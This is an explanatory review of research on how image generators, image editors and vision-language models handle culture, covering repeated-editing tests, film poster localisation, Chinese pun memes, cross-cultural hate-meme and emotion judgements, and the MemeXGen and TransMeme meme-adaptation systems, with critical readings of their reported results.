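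The generation test produced the finding that pictures with no named country look most like American ones. The default also turned out to be modern. To measure this, the researchers compared each picture's embedding $x$ with a reference point for traditional pictures, $t$, and one for modern pictures, $m$:

$$s = \cos(x,t) - \cos(x,m)$$

A negative score means the picture is closer to the modern reference point. For the HiDream model, American pictures had an average similarity of 0.73 to the traditional point and 0.83 to the modern one, so their score was −0.10. Pictures with no named country scored −0.08. All five models had negative scores for both groups.

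Most scores for the other five countries were close to zero, and the only significant one was a traditional lean for Kenya in one model, so the data don't show that the models depict all of these countries as traditional. The difference was clearer for houses and religious rituals, which generally looked traditional for most countries but often looked modern for the United States and for prompts that named no country.

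The researchers also gave the models neutral prompts for 12 occupations. Most people in the pictures had light skin. Chief executives and police officers were mostly men, and nurses and librarians were mostly women.

### Editing the same picture five times

Users who get an inaccurate picture often ask for repeated corrections. To imitate this, the researchers gave each editor a generated picture and the same instruction five times in a row, such as to make it represent a traditional wedding in Korea. Raters saw the original next to the results of the first, third and fifth rounds, in random order. The researchers averaged the raters' scores for image quality and cultural representation.

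They also computed CLIPScore, a standard measure based on the CLIP similarity between a picture and its prompt. These are the changes from the original to the fifth round, averaged over the six countries:

| Editor | Human rating | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −3% | −0.7% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | −48% | +1.4% |
| HiDream-E1.1 | −50% | +1.9% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | −49% | +3.3% |
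| NextStep-1-Large-Edit | −54% | −2.9% |

CLIPScore rose by 0.7 percent overall, while human ratings fell by an average of 44 percent, according to the paper. The most extreme case was Qwen-Image-Edit on Nigerian pictures, where CLIPScore rose by 5.1 percent and the human rating fell by 66 percent, to 1.14 out of 5. Each round of editing moves the picture closer to the words of the instruction, which raises the score. A developer who relied on CLIPScore would think the edits were harmless or even helpful.

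One standard measure, an automatic score for visual appeal, did detect the damage. It fell from above 4 to about 3, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.42 for CLIPScore. This suggests that part of the problem is ordinary loss of image quality. The human rating can't separate that from loss of cultural content, because half of it is a score for quality. Other evidence suggests that cultural content suffered too. In repeated edits of traditional wedding pictures, the colours and ornaments changed more than the setting or the period, and an automatic judge's scores, based on questions about cultural details, fell along with the human ratings.

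The results by country don't show a bias against non-Western cultures. Averaged over the five editors, ratings fell by 54 percent for the United States and 55 percent for Nigeria, but only 20 percent for India and 17 percent for Kenya. Each country had only three raters, except India, which had two, so some of these differences could come from how strict the raters were.

The starting pictures seem to have shown the right country and subject already, so an editor that changed nothing would have scored very well. Stable Diffusion 3.5's ratings barely changed, and it also altered the pictures least. The test is therefore good evidence that repeated editing does damage, but weak evidence about which editor adapts pictures best. Most editors' ratings fell most steeply between the first and third rounds, so someone unhappy with the first edit is probably better off returning to the original picture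 with a new instruction than editing the result again.

### Changing the colours and props

Another test in *Exposing Blindspots* builds a cultural scene one edit at a time, starting with a green mannequin on a white background. The editing model adds the country's capital as a background, then a sign with the capital's name in the official language, a typical food, modern clothes and finally traditional accessories. Image quality fell as the edits accumulated. The signs often contained gibberish, and the accessories got the lowest quality scores. FLUX.1 Kontext made the best-looking pictures, while Qwen-Image-Edit followed the instructions for food and clothing more closely.

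In the last test, an image-editing model has to transform a whole scene into, for example, "the Nigerian style" while keeping the person's identity and pose. The researchers inspected the results from two models but did not score them. The models kept the layout, but local details such as clothes, buildings and signs hardly changed or got worse. Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the colours or added a symbol of the country instead. These edits can look successful at a glance because the new colours and symbols are the most recognisable part of the picture.

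The editors also tended to turn scenes for other countries into drawings or paintings, while American versions stayed photographic. The wording of the instruction may partly explain this, since "Chinese style" could easily mean an ink painting, whereas "American style" doesn't suggest a particular kind of art. Longer instructions didn't make the pictures more culturally plausible in early trials, but they might still have produced fewer paintings.

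Deciding how to treat the people in a picture is harder. When the target was a country other than the United States, people often kept their original skin colour and features, which the researchers describe as weak adaptation. Turkish raters in the study by Khanuja and colleagues instead noticed that editors had changed people's skin colour and added beards and headscarves. Whether the people should change depends on how the picture will be used. An advertiser might well want a different person for each country, but a character in a story should usually remain the same person.

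General image-editing benchmarks have also started to check cultural details. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether the clothes, symbols, behaviour, background and period of an edited picture fit together. Under these rules, an edit that adds a Korean hat to an otherwise unchanged American kitchen should lose points, even if the hat itself is perfect.

### Film posters for different markets

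Most tests of image transcreation have no correct answer to compare with. Film posters provide something close to one, because studios often release different posters for the same film in different countries. *MPTc-Bench* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 582 pairs of posters for 34 target markets, selected from a pool of 38,177 films. Each pair has a poster from a country where the film was produced and a human-made poster for another market. The model receives only the first poster.

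Posters also differ from the ramen photograph because an editor can't replace the actors or the story, so most of the adaptation is in the text, layout, colours and style.

To separate small changes from large ones, Lin and colleagues reduced each poster to a string of 64 ones and zeros that summarises its appearance. The distance between two posters is the number of positions at which their strings differ:

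$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} [h_i(a) \neq h_i(b)]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they don't. The 187 pairs with a distance below 12 look nearly identical apart from the text and form the text-only task. The 395 pairs with a distance above 30 look very different and form the redesign task. The researchers dropped the pairs in between.

A vision-language model first plans the edits, including the exact translation of the title, and an image editor then carries them out. GPT-5.1 judged the results by choosing between the machine's poster and the human one. The table shows how often it chose the machine's version when GPT-4.1 wrote the plans. The last column compares the title on the redesigned poster with the title on the human poster, where 100 is a perfect match. The planned titles scored about 57, so a score near 57 means the image editor barely lowered the match.

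| Editor | Wins, text only | Wins, redesign | Title match, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 54.1% | 67.9% | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 11.6% | 41.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 8.2% | 10.2% | 38.9 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 33.8 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.5% | 1.4% | 30.4 |
| Step1X-Edit | 1.1% | 0.8% | 29.3 |

Most editors struggled mainly with rendering text, and often turned a reasonable title in the plan into nonsense. Gemini 3 has largely solved this problem, so the quality of the plan matters more, especially for redesigns. When a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the plans, Gemini 3's share of wins fell from 67.9 to 40.1 percent on redesigns and from 54.1 to 43.5 percent on text-only edits.

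The automatic judge's results suggest that the best system beats human designers, and by more on redesigns, the harder task. Human raters disagreed about redesigns. Three people judged Gemini 3's posters for mainland China, and they preferred the machine's version in 60.0 percent of judgments on text-only edits but only 31.2 percent on redesigns. The test was small, with 10 text-only posters and 16 redesigns, and the 67.9 percent covers many markets rather than one, but there is still reason to doubt the automatic judge here. Lin and colleagues checked it by having it choose which of two human-made posters for the same film would appeal more to viewers in a given market. It chose the poster made for that market 96.8 percent of the time. But it could usually have made that choice from the language on the posters alone, so the check is little evidence that it can predict what Chinese filmgoers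 like.

The raters' complaints help explain the difference. In 37.5 percent of their judgments on redesigns, they found elements that nothing in the original poster supported, and in 12.5 percent they found that the film had lost some of its identity. One plan for Japan added a Japanese-style room, although nothing about the film called for one. Lin and colleagues found that both planning models relied too much on stereotypes, and that a stereotyped poster could still beat the human one in the automatic comparison.

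The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the planning model to "strongly localize" the poster and listed cultural references among the things it could change. Such instructions make a model likely to add a Japanese room, much as the language models that revise prompts add pyramids to prompts about Egypt. A film studio's designer would know that a French film doesn't need to look Japanese for a Japanese audience.

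The poster results therefore show clear progress since 2024 in carrying out edits and writing text, but less progress in judging which cultural changes make sense. They can't show whether edits for Nigeria have improved, because Egypt is the only African market in the benchmark.

### Cultural relevance and preserved meaning

One way to improve an image editor is to train it on pairs of original and well-adapted pictures, but few such pairs exist. Lin, Zhang and Chu (2026), in *From Editing to Transcreation*, made their own from 1,271 photographs from China. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote instructions for adapting each photograph to Japan or the United States, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image carried them out. People then checked whether the instructions made sense and whether the edited pictures followed them. This left 594 pairs for Japan and 543 for the United States.

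The researchers fine-tuned Step1X-Edit, an open editor, on 259 pairs for each target country, and kept 270 Japanese and 219 American pairs for testing. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-8B, scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Target and editor | Visible change | Cultural relevance | Consistency of meaning | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Step1X-Edit | 3.60 | 2.47 | 4.54 | 3.12 |
| Japan, fine-tuned | 4.34 | 3.13 | 3.67 | 3.59 |
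| Japan, Gemini | 3.28 | 2.68 | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| United States, Step1X-Edit | 3.53 | 2.24 | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| United States, fine-tuned | 4.44 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| United States, Gemini | 3.55 | 2.55 | 4.00 | 4.19 |

Fine-tuning raised cultural relevance by about 0.7 points for both countries, but consistency of meaning fell by 0.9 points for Japan and 1.0 for the United States. Relevance rose most for subjects with a distinctive local look, such as architecture, clothing, art and religion. Animals improved little, probably because changing a bird's species gives the judge almost no clue to the country. No human raters checked these scores, and the poster study shows how far an automatic judge's scores can differ from people's.

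Some loss of meaning seems hard to avoid, since replacing something in a picture removes information. But the trade-off between cultural relevance and consistency is weaker than the averages suggest. Across the fine-tuned editor's pictures, the correlation between the two was only −0.25, so a picture could easily score high on both. Gemini's pictures for Japan also scored higher on cultural relevance than those from the original Step1X-Edit, with almost identical consistency. The fine-tuned editor changed the pictures much more than Gemini or the original Step1X-Edit did, so it may have lost some of the meaning through changes unrelated to culture.

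The size of the loss also depends on what counts as meaning. The judge scored how much of the original information survived. By that standard, replacing broccoli with bell peppers in *Inside Out* would lower the score, although the swap preserves the point of the scene. Telling both the editor and the judge what the picture is for would help. For a worksheet, the instructions could require the number of objects of each colour to stay the same, which is easy to check. For a film scene, they could require a vegetable that children in the target country dislike, and people from that country would have to say whether the editor had found one.

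## How well models understand humour and emotion across cultures

An editor must understand the point of a picture to preserve it, and this is especially hard with jokes. To understand a meme, a vision-language model must read the caption, recognise what the picture shows and know the phrase or event that connects them. It must also work out the sender's attitude, such as whether they are mocking a friend or themselves. *MemeQA*, by Nguyen, Li and colleagues, divides the task into seven aspects and tests them with more than 9,000 multiple-choice questions.

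### A Chinese pun about a burger

One meme in *PunMemeCN*, a collection by Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), shows a burger with several layers and a drop of sweat on its face. The caption is 吃堡了撑的 (*chī bǎo le chēng de*), literally something like "eat burger and feel stuffed". The word for burger, 堡 (*bǎo*), sounds exactly like 饱 (*bǎo*), which means "full". The caption is a pun on 吃饱了撑的, a common phrase for people who have eaten too much and make trouble because they have nothing better to do, and the sweat adds to the exasperation.

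In an example from Xu and colleagues, two players are complaining about a game update that weakened their favourite characters for no good reason, and one of them replies with the burger picture. Read literally, the picture is a joke about overeating, which would suit a chat about lunch. Neither the picture nor the written caption mentions pointless changes, and the complaint comes entirely from a phrase that the reader has to hear.

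### Detecting puns, judging sentiment and choosing replies

PunMemeCN contains 1,959 Chinese memes. For each of its 653 pun memes there are two without a pun, one with a similar picture and one with a similar caption. The benchmark has three tasks:

- decide whether a meme contains a pun
- judge the sentiment of a pun meme, meaning its target (the sender, someone else or both) and whether it is positive, neutral or negative
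- choose the best of four pun memes as the last message in a chat

GPT-4o wrote the 2,008 chats, and people checked and revised them. In the easy version of the third task, the three wrong answers are random. In the hard version, they resemble the chat or the right answer in wording, picture or sentiment. Xu and colleagues tested 11 models and had three people who hadn't labelled the memes answer 200 questions per task. These are the percentages correct for three of the models when they also received the caption as text:

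| | Puns | Non-puns | Sentiment | Reply, hard | Reply, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.4 | 51.0 | 38.2 | 48.5 | 59.4 |
| InternVL-2.5-78B | 94.9 | 72.8 | 33.7 | 45.6 | 53.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 95.0 | 87.0 | 89.5 | 96.5 |

The high scores in the first column mean little, because most models called nearly everything a pun. The sentiment scores are also less impressive than they look, because about a quarter of the pun memes are negative towards someone else, and a model that always gave that answer would score roughly 25 percent.

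Homophones, words that sound alike, caused the most persistent errors. GPT-4o could convert captions to pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds, with 99 percent accuracy, but adding the pinyin to the prompt generally didn't help. One picture of a steamed fish has the caption 蒸多鱼 (*zhēng duō yú*), which should remind the reader of 真多余 (*zhēn duō yú*), "truly unnecessary". GPT-4o instead suggested 争夺鱼 (*zhēng duó yú*), "fighting over fish", which is about as close in sound but isn't something people commonly say. This mistake suggests that the model needed to know which phrases are familiar, which pinyin doesn't show.

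Fine-tuning on labelled memes fixed the bias towards answering "pun" in the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raising the share of non-puns it recognised from 25.2 to 94.8 percent, but the model still couldn't explain most homophones. Puns also made harmful memes harder for automatic detectors to catch.

The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably do better. The benchmark also has no matching set of English memes, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between models and people is cultural. Some of it is probably a general difficulty with memes. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on memes from five Reddit communities, together with the posts and comments around them. The models often missed information in the conversation, or focused on visual details and overlooked why someone had posted the meme.

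*SEA-MU*, an unfinished benchmark, extends this work to Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian memes. Its open-ended questions require reasoning from cultural common sense, whereas many cultural benchmarks only test whether a model can recall a fact. In early experiments with Thai memes, open models had trouble with this reasoning. SEA-MU has no published scores yet, so it can't show whether Thai memes are harder for models than Chinese or American ones.

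### Whose judgement of offence models follow

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) ran the most direct test of whether models favour one culture's idea of offence. In *Multi3Hate*, they translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judge whether each meme was hate speech. At least five people per country judged each meme, and the majority decided the label.

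Only the German raters considered a meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. The caption seems to be about a party unless the reader knows that it refers to New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints about that night, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off a dispute about Germany's refugee policy.

On average, raters from two different countries agreed on 74 percent of the memes. Raters from the United States and Germany agreed most often (78 percent), and those from the United States and India least often (67 percent). Much of this disagreement would exist without any cultural difference. When Bui and colleagues formed random groups of raters from all five countries, two of these groups agreed on only 79 percent. But the gap between the United States and India is still far too large to be due to chance.

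The researchers then tested five vision-language models in 50 combinations of model, meme language and type of input. In 42 of them, the model's answers matched the American labels best, compared with about 10 expected if the models favoured no country. The best model matched 75.8 percent of the American labels but only 63.1 percent of the Indian ones. Prompting in another country's main language didn't remove the American lead.

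The models' closer agreement with American raters could partly reflect a tendency to label few memes hateful. American raters called 51 percent of the memes hateful, the lowest share, compared with 60 percent for Indian raters and 63 percent for Chinese raters. But a model with this tendency should also match Indian raters slightly better than Chinese ones, and the best model did the opposite. The memes also came from an English-language website, so the models may have had more information about their American references. The American lead might be smaller for memes that originated in India.

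### How prompt language and translation affect hate detection

In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested seven general models on memes that people had made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They gave the models instructions in English or in the meme's own language, with either no examples or one example for each label.

Their main measure is macro-F1, which is useful when one label is much more common than the other. For each label,

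$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of memes that correctly got the label, $FP$ the number that wrongly got it, and $FN$ the number that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, and 1 is a perfect score. These are the averages over the six languages:

| Model | No example, English | No example, native | With examples, English | With examples, native |
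|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese) | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| CogVLM2 (English) | 0.481 | 0.302 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

Native-language prompts did not consistently improve detection in Wang and colleagues' table, although their abstract says the prompts improve it significantly. Without examples, native-language prompts lowered the average for five of the seven models. With examples, they helped four models and hurt three, in some cases negligibly. Adding examples helped more reliably than using native-language prompts, especially for the weakest models.

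Results for single languages can be very fragile. Gemini's score on German memes rose from 0.635 to 0.708 when the prompt was in German, which looks like a solid gain. But its published error rates fit a test set of only 11 hateful memes and 8 harmless ones. With the English prompt, it would have caught 10 of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{20+5+1} + \frac{6}{6+1+5}\right) \approx 0.635$$

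With 4 false alarms instead of 5, the result is 0.708. The entire gain therefore seems to come from one meme.

GPT-4o mini's drop on Arabic memes is more convincing because it is so large. Switching from an English to an Arabic prompt cut its score from 0.655 to 0.316 and raised the share of harmless memes it flagged from 22 to 57 percent. Wang and colleagues think the Arabic prompt made it react to individual sensitive words. Adding examples lowered the share of harmless memes it flagged to 10 percent.

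Translating a meme's caption also lowered scores for all the models. One Arabic meme's caption literally means "You made me hate girls". In Arabic it is a harmless exaggeration in a lovers' quarrel, but in English it looks like hatred of a protected group. Translation can also hide hate, for example by removing the sarcasm from a Bengali caption. However, the researchers left any text inside the picture untranslated, so models often received the same caption in two languages. This mismatch may itself have lowered scores, or the original text may have helped the models recover some of the lost meaning.

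Wang and colleagues conclude that models converge on Western safety norms. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they compared the models' outputs only with the labels that came with each set of memes, not with how people from several countries judged the same meme. Bui and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point, but they studied older models.

### Emotions that viewers see in the same picture

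A model can correctly identify what a picture shows but wrongly predict how it makes people feel. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared models with native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic who viewed the same 6,792 artworks. Each viewer chose one of nine emotion labels, such as awe, sadness or contentment, and the majority choice in each group became that group's label. For a picture of a solitary figure watching the moon, Chinese speakers mostly saw loneliness and chose sadness, while the other two groups chose contentment.

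All three groups chose the same emotion for only 13.6 percent of the artworks. Some of the differences must be noise, since each group had only four or five viewers per picture on average. But agreement was much higher within groups than between them, so noise can't explain all of them. Emotion words that don't translate exactly might explain some of the rest.

The researchers tested 16 models, giving each the picture and the target culture. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best overall, choosing the group's label 49.9 percent of the time. All 16 did best on English speakers' labels, and nearly all did worst on Arabic speakers'. The table compares three of the models with the average share of viewers who chose their own group's majority emotion. That share roughly estimates how well a person from the group would do, but is slightly too high because each viewer's own vote counts towards the majority.

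| Group | Viewers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Chinese | 76.3% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 41.8% |
| Arabic | 70.1% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

Gemini was about 12 points behind viewers for English, 26 for Chinese and 31 for Arabic. The groups were geographically narrow, since about 70 percent of the newly recruited English speakers lived in the United Kingdom and 74 percent of the Arabic speakers in Egypt.

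Part of the gap comes from writing the prompts in each group's language. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B in English what Chinese viewers would feel, its accuracy rose from 38.7 to 49.6 percent. For Arabic viewers, switching to English made almost no difference.

The researchers tried to supply the missing knowledge by listing things that appear in pictures, such as a full moon, and the emotion each group most often associated with each one. Adding relevant entries to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 38.7 to 63.9 percent for Chinese and from 38.0 to 44.2 percent for Arabic. However, random entries raised the Chinese score to 55.1 percent, probably because they revealed which emotions are common in the Chinese labels. Only about a third of the Chinese gain therefore came from choosing relevant entries. Random entries lowered the Arabic score, so the smaller Arabic gain is better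 evidence that the knowledge itself helped.

As with the puns, fine-tuning improved Qwen's labels but not its explanations. Its overall accuracy rose from 44.8 to 68.5 percent, close to the rate at which viewers agreed with each other. But its explanations got worse, and Chinese speakers preferred the original model's in 76 percent of comparisons.

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on emotion in everyday scenes with 400 combinations of a picture and a short story in each of seven languages. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many people in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 41.1 percent, with 50.3 percent in English and 29.1 percent in Japanese. These scores understate how well models would do on ordinary pictures, because the researchers selected scenes for which models had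 given different answers in different languages.

English prompts had an advantage here too. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, matched Japanese speakers' answers 30.5 percent of the time with Japanese prompts, 39.3 percent with Arabic ones and 44.1 percent with English ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that prompting in the speakers' own language may bring out stereotypes. A simpler possibility is that the model follows instructions better in English. A user who writes in Japanese may therefore get a worse account of Japanese feelings than one who writes in English.

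### Facial expressions in generated pictures

There is much less evidence on whether image generators give people from every culture the same facial expressions, such as the same broad smile. The closest studies examine other differences. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found that three image generators drew women looking happier than men, and men looking more neutral or angry. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used four Western and four Chinese models to generate 56,000 faces from prompts for six emotions and a neutral prompt that named no emotion. It examined which kinds of people the models draw for each emotion, rather than what expression they give a person from a particular country.

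A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask a model to generate the same scene, such as a family posing for a photograph, in many countries without naming an emotion. They could then compare the expressions with those in real photographs from each country, because identical smiles would be a fault only if families in those countries pose differently. People from each country should judge the faces, since the results on artworks give little reason to trust a model's reading of emotion outside English.

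## Adapting memes between Chinese and American audiences

Adapting a meme is harder than explaining it, because the new version also has to be funny. Two systems from 2026, MemeXGen and TransMeme, adapt memes between Chinese and American audiences, and researchers tested both in each direction. The tests don't settle which country's memes are easier to adapt for the other's audience, partly because MemeXGen's published results contradict each other.

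### How MemeXGen adapts a meme

MemeXGen comes from researchers at Santa Clara University in California. Zhao (2025), in *Bridging Cultural Gaps with Vision-Language Models for Automated Meme Transcreation*, a master's thesis, had already described the same pipeline. The idea is to keep meme formats that people everywhere recognise and replace whatever is specific to one culture. There are three stages:

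1. LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, analyses the meme. Its instructions ask for the culture-specific elements, the core joke or emotion, equivalents in the target culture, a new caption and a description of a suitable picture.
2. FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast image generator, draws a new picture from the description.
3. The system places the new caption on the picture.

This resembles the pipeline in which Khanuja and colleagues had a language model rewrite a picture's caption for Brazil, except that MemeXGen draws a new picture instead of editing the old one. The image generator never sees the original meme, so a facial expression that the joke depends on is lost unless LLaVA describes it. LLaVA's descriptions can also be wrong. One describes the cartoon cat Tom as "wearing his usual red shirt", although Tom normally wears no clothes.

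LLaVA 1.6 was released on January 30, 2024 (LLaVA, 2024), two years before MemeXGen appeared. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), which introduced a competing model, noted that open models such as LLaVA were trained mostly on English data and were worse at reading text in other languages. MemeXGen needs LLaVA to read Chinese in one direction and write it in the other, so this weakness could hurt both.

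The researchers collected 3,165 Chinese memes from the social networks Xiaohongshu and Weibo and 3,150 American ones from Reddit, after removing offensive and political material. The dataset pairs each of these 6,315 memes with the system's adaptation of it. The adaptations show what the pipeline produces and are not necessarily correct, so a developer who trained another model on all the pairs would also teach it MemeXGen's mistakes.

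### Two adaptations, one of them unsuccessful

One American meme in the dataset shows somebody raiding a fridge, with a caption written like a script: "Nobody: Absolutely nobody: Me at 3 am:". The blank lines after "nobody" are part of the joke and mean that no one asked for this behaviour. MemeXGen's Chinese version shows a cartoon cat staring at food, with the caption 深夜两点的我, roughly "me at two in the morning".

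The researchers count this as a success. They explain that Chinese memes often use animals, that the shorter caption is more concise, and that 2 a.m. suits Chinese sleep patterns better. The new version keeps the experience of wanting food in the middle of the night, but it loses the joke about nobody having asked, and a cat staring at food looks less guilty than a person with the fridge open. The change of hour seems pointless, since 3 a.m. would confuse few people in China.

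The other example is a meme that pairs the Chinese word 内卷 (*nèijuǎn*), usually translated as "involution", with a picture of exhausted students. MemeXGen turned it into a picture of an office worker with the caption "The grind never stops".

According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Feeling burned out?* (2025), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the word "involution" in 1963 to describe farmers in Indonesia who worked harder and harder for less and less food. When a later book on Chinese tax collectors was translated into Chinese, the translators used *neijuan* for the term, from the words for "inner" and "to roll". *Neijuan* became popular slang after a 2020 interview with the anthropologist Biao Xiang, who describes it as "competing with other people for no purpose, yet you cannot quit". A video of a student at an elite university using a laptop while cycling at night became a symbol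 of it.

The American caption "The grind never stops" conveys the exhaustion in the Chinese meme but not the competition. The MemeXGen researchers acknowledge this loss and attribute it to the lack of an exact American equivalent. The phrase can even be a boast about working hard, which is nearly the opposite of the Chinese complaint.

However, a meme doesn't need an exact equivalent of a word if it can show the situation. "Rat race" would be closer, since it suggests a competition that is pointless and hard to leave. The meme could also show a theatre where the front row has stood up to see better, so everyone behind has to stand too and nobody sees any better than before. An American who has never heard of involution would understand it. The failure may therefore be due as much to a lack of imagination as to untranslatable vocabulary.

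### Why the number of cheerful memes matters

The researchers had a Qwen model sort all the original memes into six emotions:

| Emotion | Chinese memes | American memes |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| Anger | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Sadness | 8.2% | 3.2% |
| Surprise | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Fear | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Disgust | 3.0% | 4.4% |

With this mix, a system that ignored the memes' content and gave every one a cheerful tone would still get the emotion right about seven times out of ten. This matters when interpreting scores for intent preservation, which measure how well an adaptation keeps the original's message, humour and emotional effect. Raters gave MemeXGen's American versions of Chinese memes an average of 3.84 out of 5, which seems fairly good.

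Suppose that cheerful memes scored 4.2 and all others 3.0 (invented figures). With 70 percent cheerful memes, the average is

$$0.7 \times 4.2 + 0.3 \times 3.0 = 3.84$$

If only half the memes were cheerful, the same system would average 3.60. The published average doesn't show how well MemeXGen adapts bitter or angry memes, and the researchers warn that it may be too high for emotionally complex ones. Separate scores for each emotion would show this.

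The emotion labels are also uncertain. A joke about exhaustion is both funny and unhappy, but a model has to choose one label for it. In the artworks study by Chen and colleagues, models often misjudged Chinese viewers' emotions. The MemeXGen researchers attribute the higher share of sadness in the Chinese memes to greater acceptance of melancholic humour, but it may instead reflect unreliable labels or differences in what people post on Weibo and Reddit.

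### Contradictory results on direction

Three bilingual raters scored MemeXGen's adaptations from 1 to 5 for caption quality, image quality, how well the two work together, cultural fit and intent preservation. Cultural fit covers how appropriate, natural and relatable the result is for its new audience. The main finding in the text of the paper is that adapting American memes for Chinese audiences works better than the reverse, with 4.48 against 3.93. The results table shows the opposite. These are the averages of the three raters' scores in the table:

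| Rating | Chinese to American | American to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Caption quality | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Image quality | 4.05 | 3.75 |
| Caption and image together | 4.23 | 3.89 |
| Cultural fit | 4.03 | 3.64 |
| Intent preservation | 3.84 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.07 | 3.80 |

All three raters and all six automatic judges gave higher overall scores to the American versions of Chinese memes than to the Chinese versions of American memes. Only the captions were slightly better in the Chinese versions.

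Swapped column headings would be the simplest explanation, but they can't account for the figures in the text. Swapping the columns would give 4.07 against 3.80, a gap of 0.27, while the text has a gap of 0.55. The averages for each rater in the paper's appendix also support the table. They are 4.42, 4.09 and 3.31, with a mean of 3.94, which is what the two columns of the table give when combined:

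$$\frac{4.07 + 3.80}{2} \approx 3.94$$

The figures in the text would average about 4.21 instead. The text also gives 4.07 as the mean for the whole system, but that is the mean for Chinese-to-American adaptations only. The same is true of its summary figures for captions (4.20), caption and image together (4.23) and intent preservation (3.84).

The differences between the two directions in the table are also oddly uniform. Image quality falls by 0.27 to 0.33 points and caption quality rises by 0.04 to 0.08 for all nine judges, human and automatic. The other three ratings are almost as uniform, even though some of the automatic judges' scores have practically no correlation with people's. Judges who disagree that much about individual memes would normally disagree more about the size of a difference. Until somebody recalculates the averages from the raw scores, neither the text nor the table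 is good evidence about the effect of direction.

The researchers offer three reasons why American memes should be easier to adapt. American memes often use characters known worldwide, while Chinese ones rely more on wordplay and unstated knowledge. Models also train on more American material, and raters may be stricter about adaptations for Americans. All three reasons are plausible, but if the table is right, American memes were not easier to adapt.

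MemeXGen's output partly supports the point about characters. One of its Chinese adaptations pairs SpongeBob with a caption about a father who thinks his child is up early to study, when the child is actually playing a fourteenth game in a row. Another, which got full marks, uses Bugs Bunny for a student who has stayed up all night to finish an assignment. But a famous character isn't enough to make a meme funny. One of the worst adaptations, which scored 1.4, put Looney Tunes characters next to a New Year greeting about a family photo.

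People may also recognise the character without understanding the meme. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Qin et al., 2026) collected American memes and tested 63 Chinese participants on them. The participants chose the right explanation only 58.8 percent of the time. The American contributors also tried to predict how people from other cultures would misread the memes, and were often wrong. For example, an American might expect a foreigner to take "Netflix and chill" as an invitation to watch a film, but the actual misunderstanding may be one the American would not think of.

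These memes were probably harder to adapt than average, since Zhu and colleagues dropped the ones that American raters considered culturally unimportant. The study shows that many American memes are hard to adapt for Chinese audiences, but it included no Chinese memes, so it can't show whether those are harder to adapt for Americans.

### TransMeme's five agents

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TransMeme*, presented at the ACM Multimedia conference, divide the work among five agents, which are language or vision-language models with separate instructions:

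- The Interpreter works out the joke, the attitude behind it and how much it depends on the picture.
- The Coordinator sends simple memes down a short path and difficult ones through the full process.
- The Adapter decides how far to depart from the original. It can translate literally, rephrase slightly or replace a cultural reference, and it also plans any changes to the picture.
- The Rewriter writes three possible captions.
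- The Critic scores the captions, picks one and can send the work back for revision.

The image model Qwen-Image-2.0 then produces the finished meme. Unlike MemeXGen, TransMeme can keep the original picture and change only the words, which is often the safest choice when the joke depends on an expression.

The agents are useful when a literal translation would be misleading. One Chinese meme announces the sender's period with a common euphemism about an aunt visiting. The system recognised the euphemism, so the English version is not about a visiting relative. In an English meme, someone celebrates their eighteenth birthday in a bar where they are already a regular. Readers need to know the legal drinking age to see the irony.

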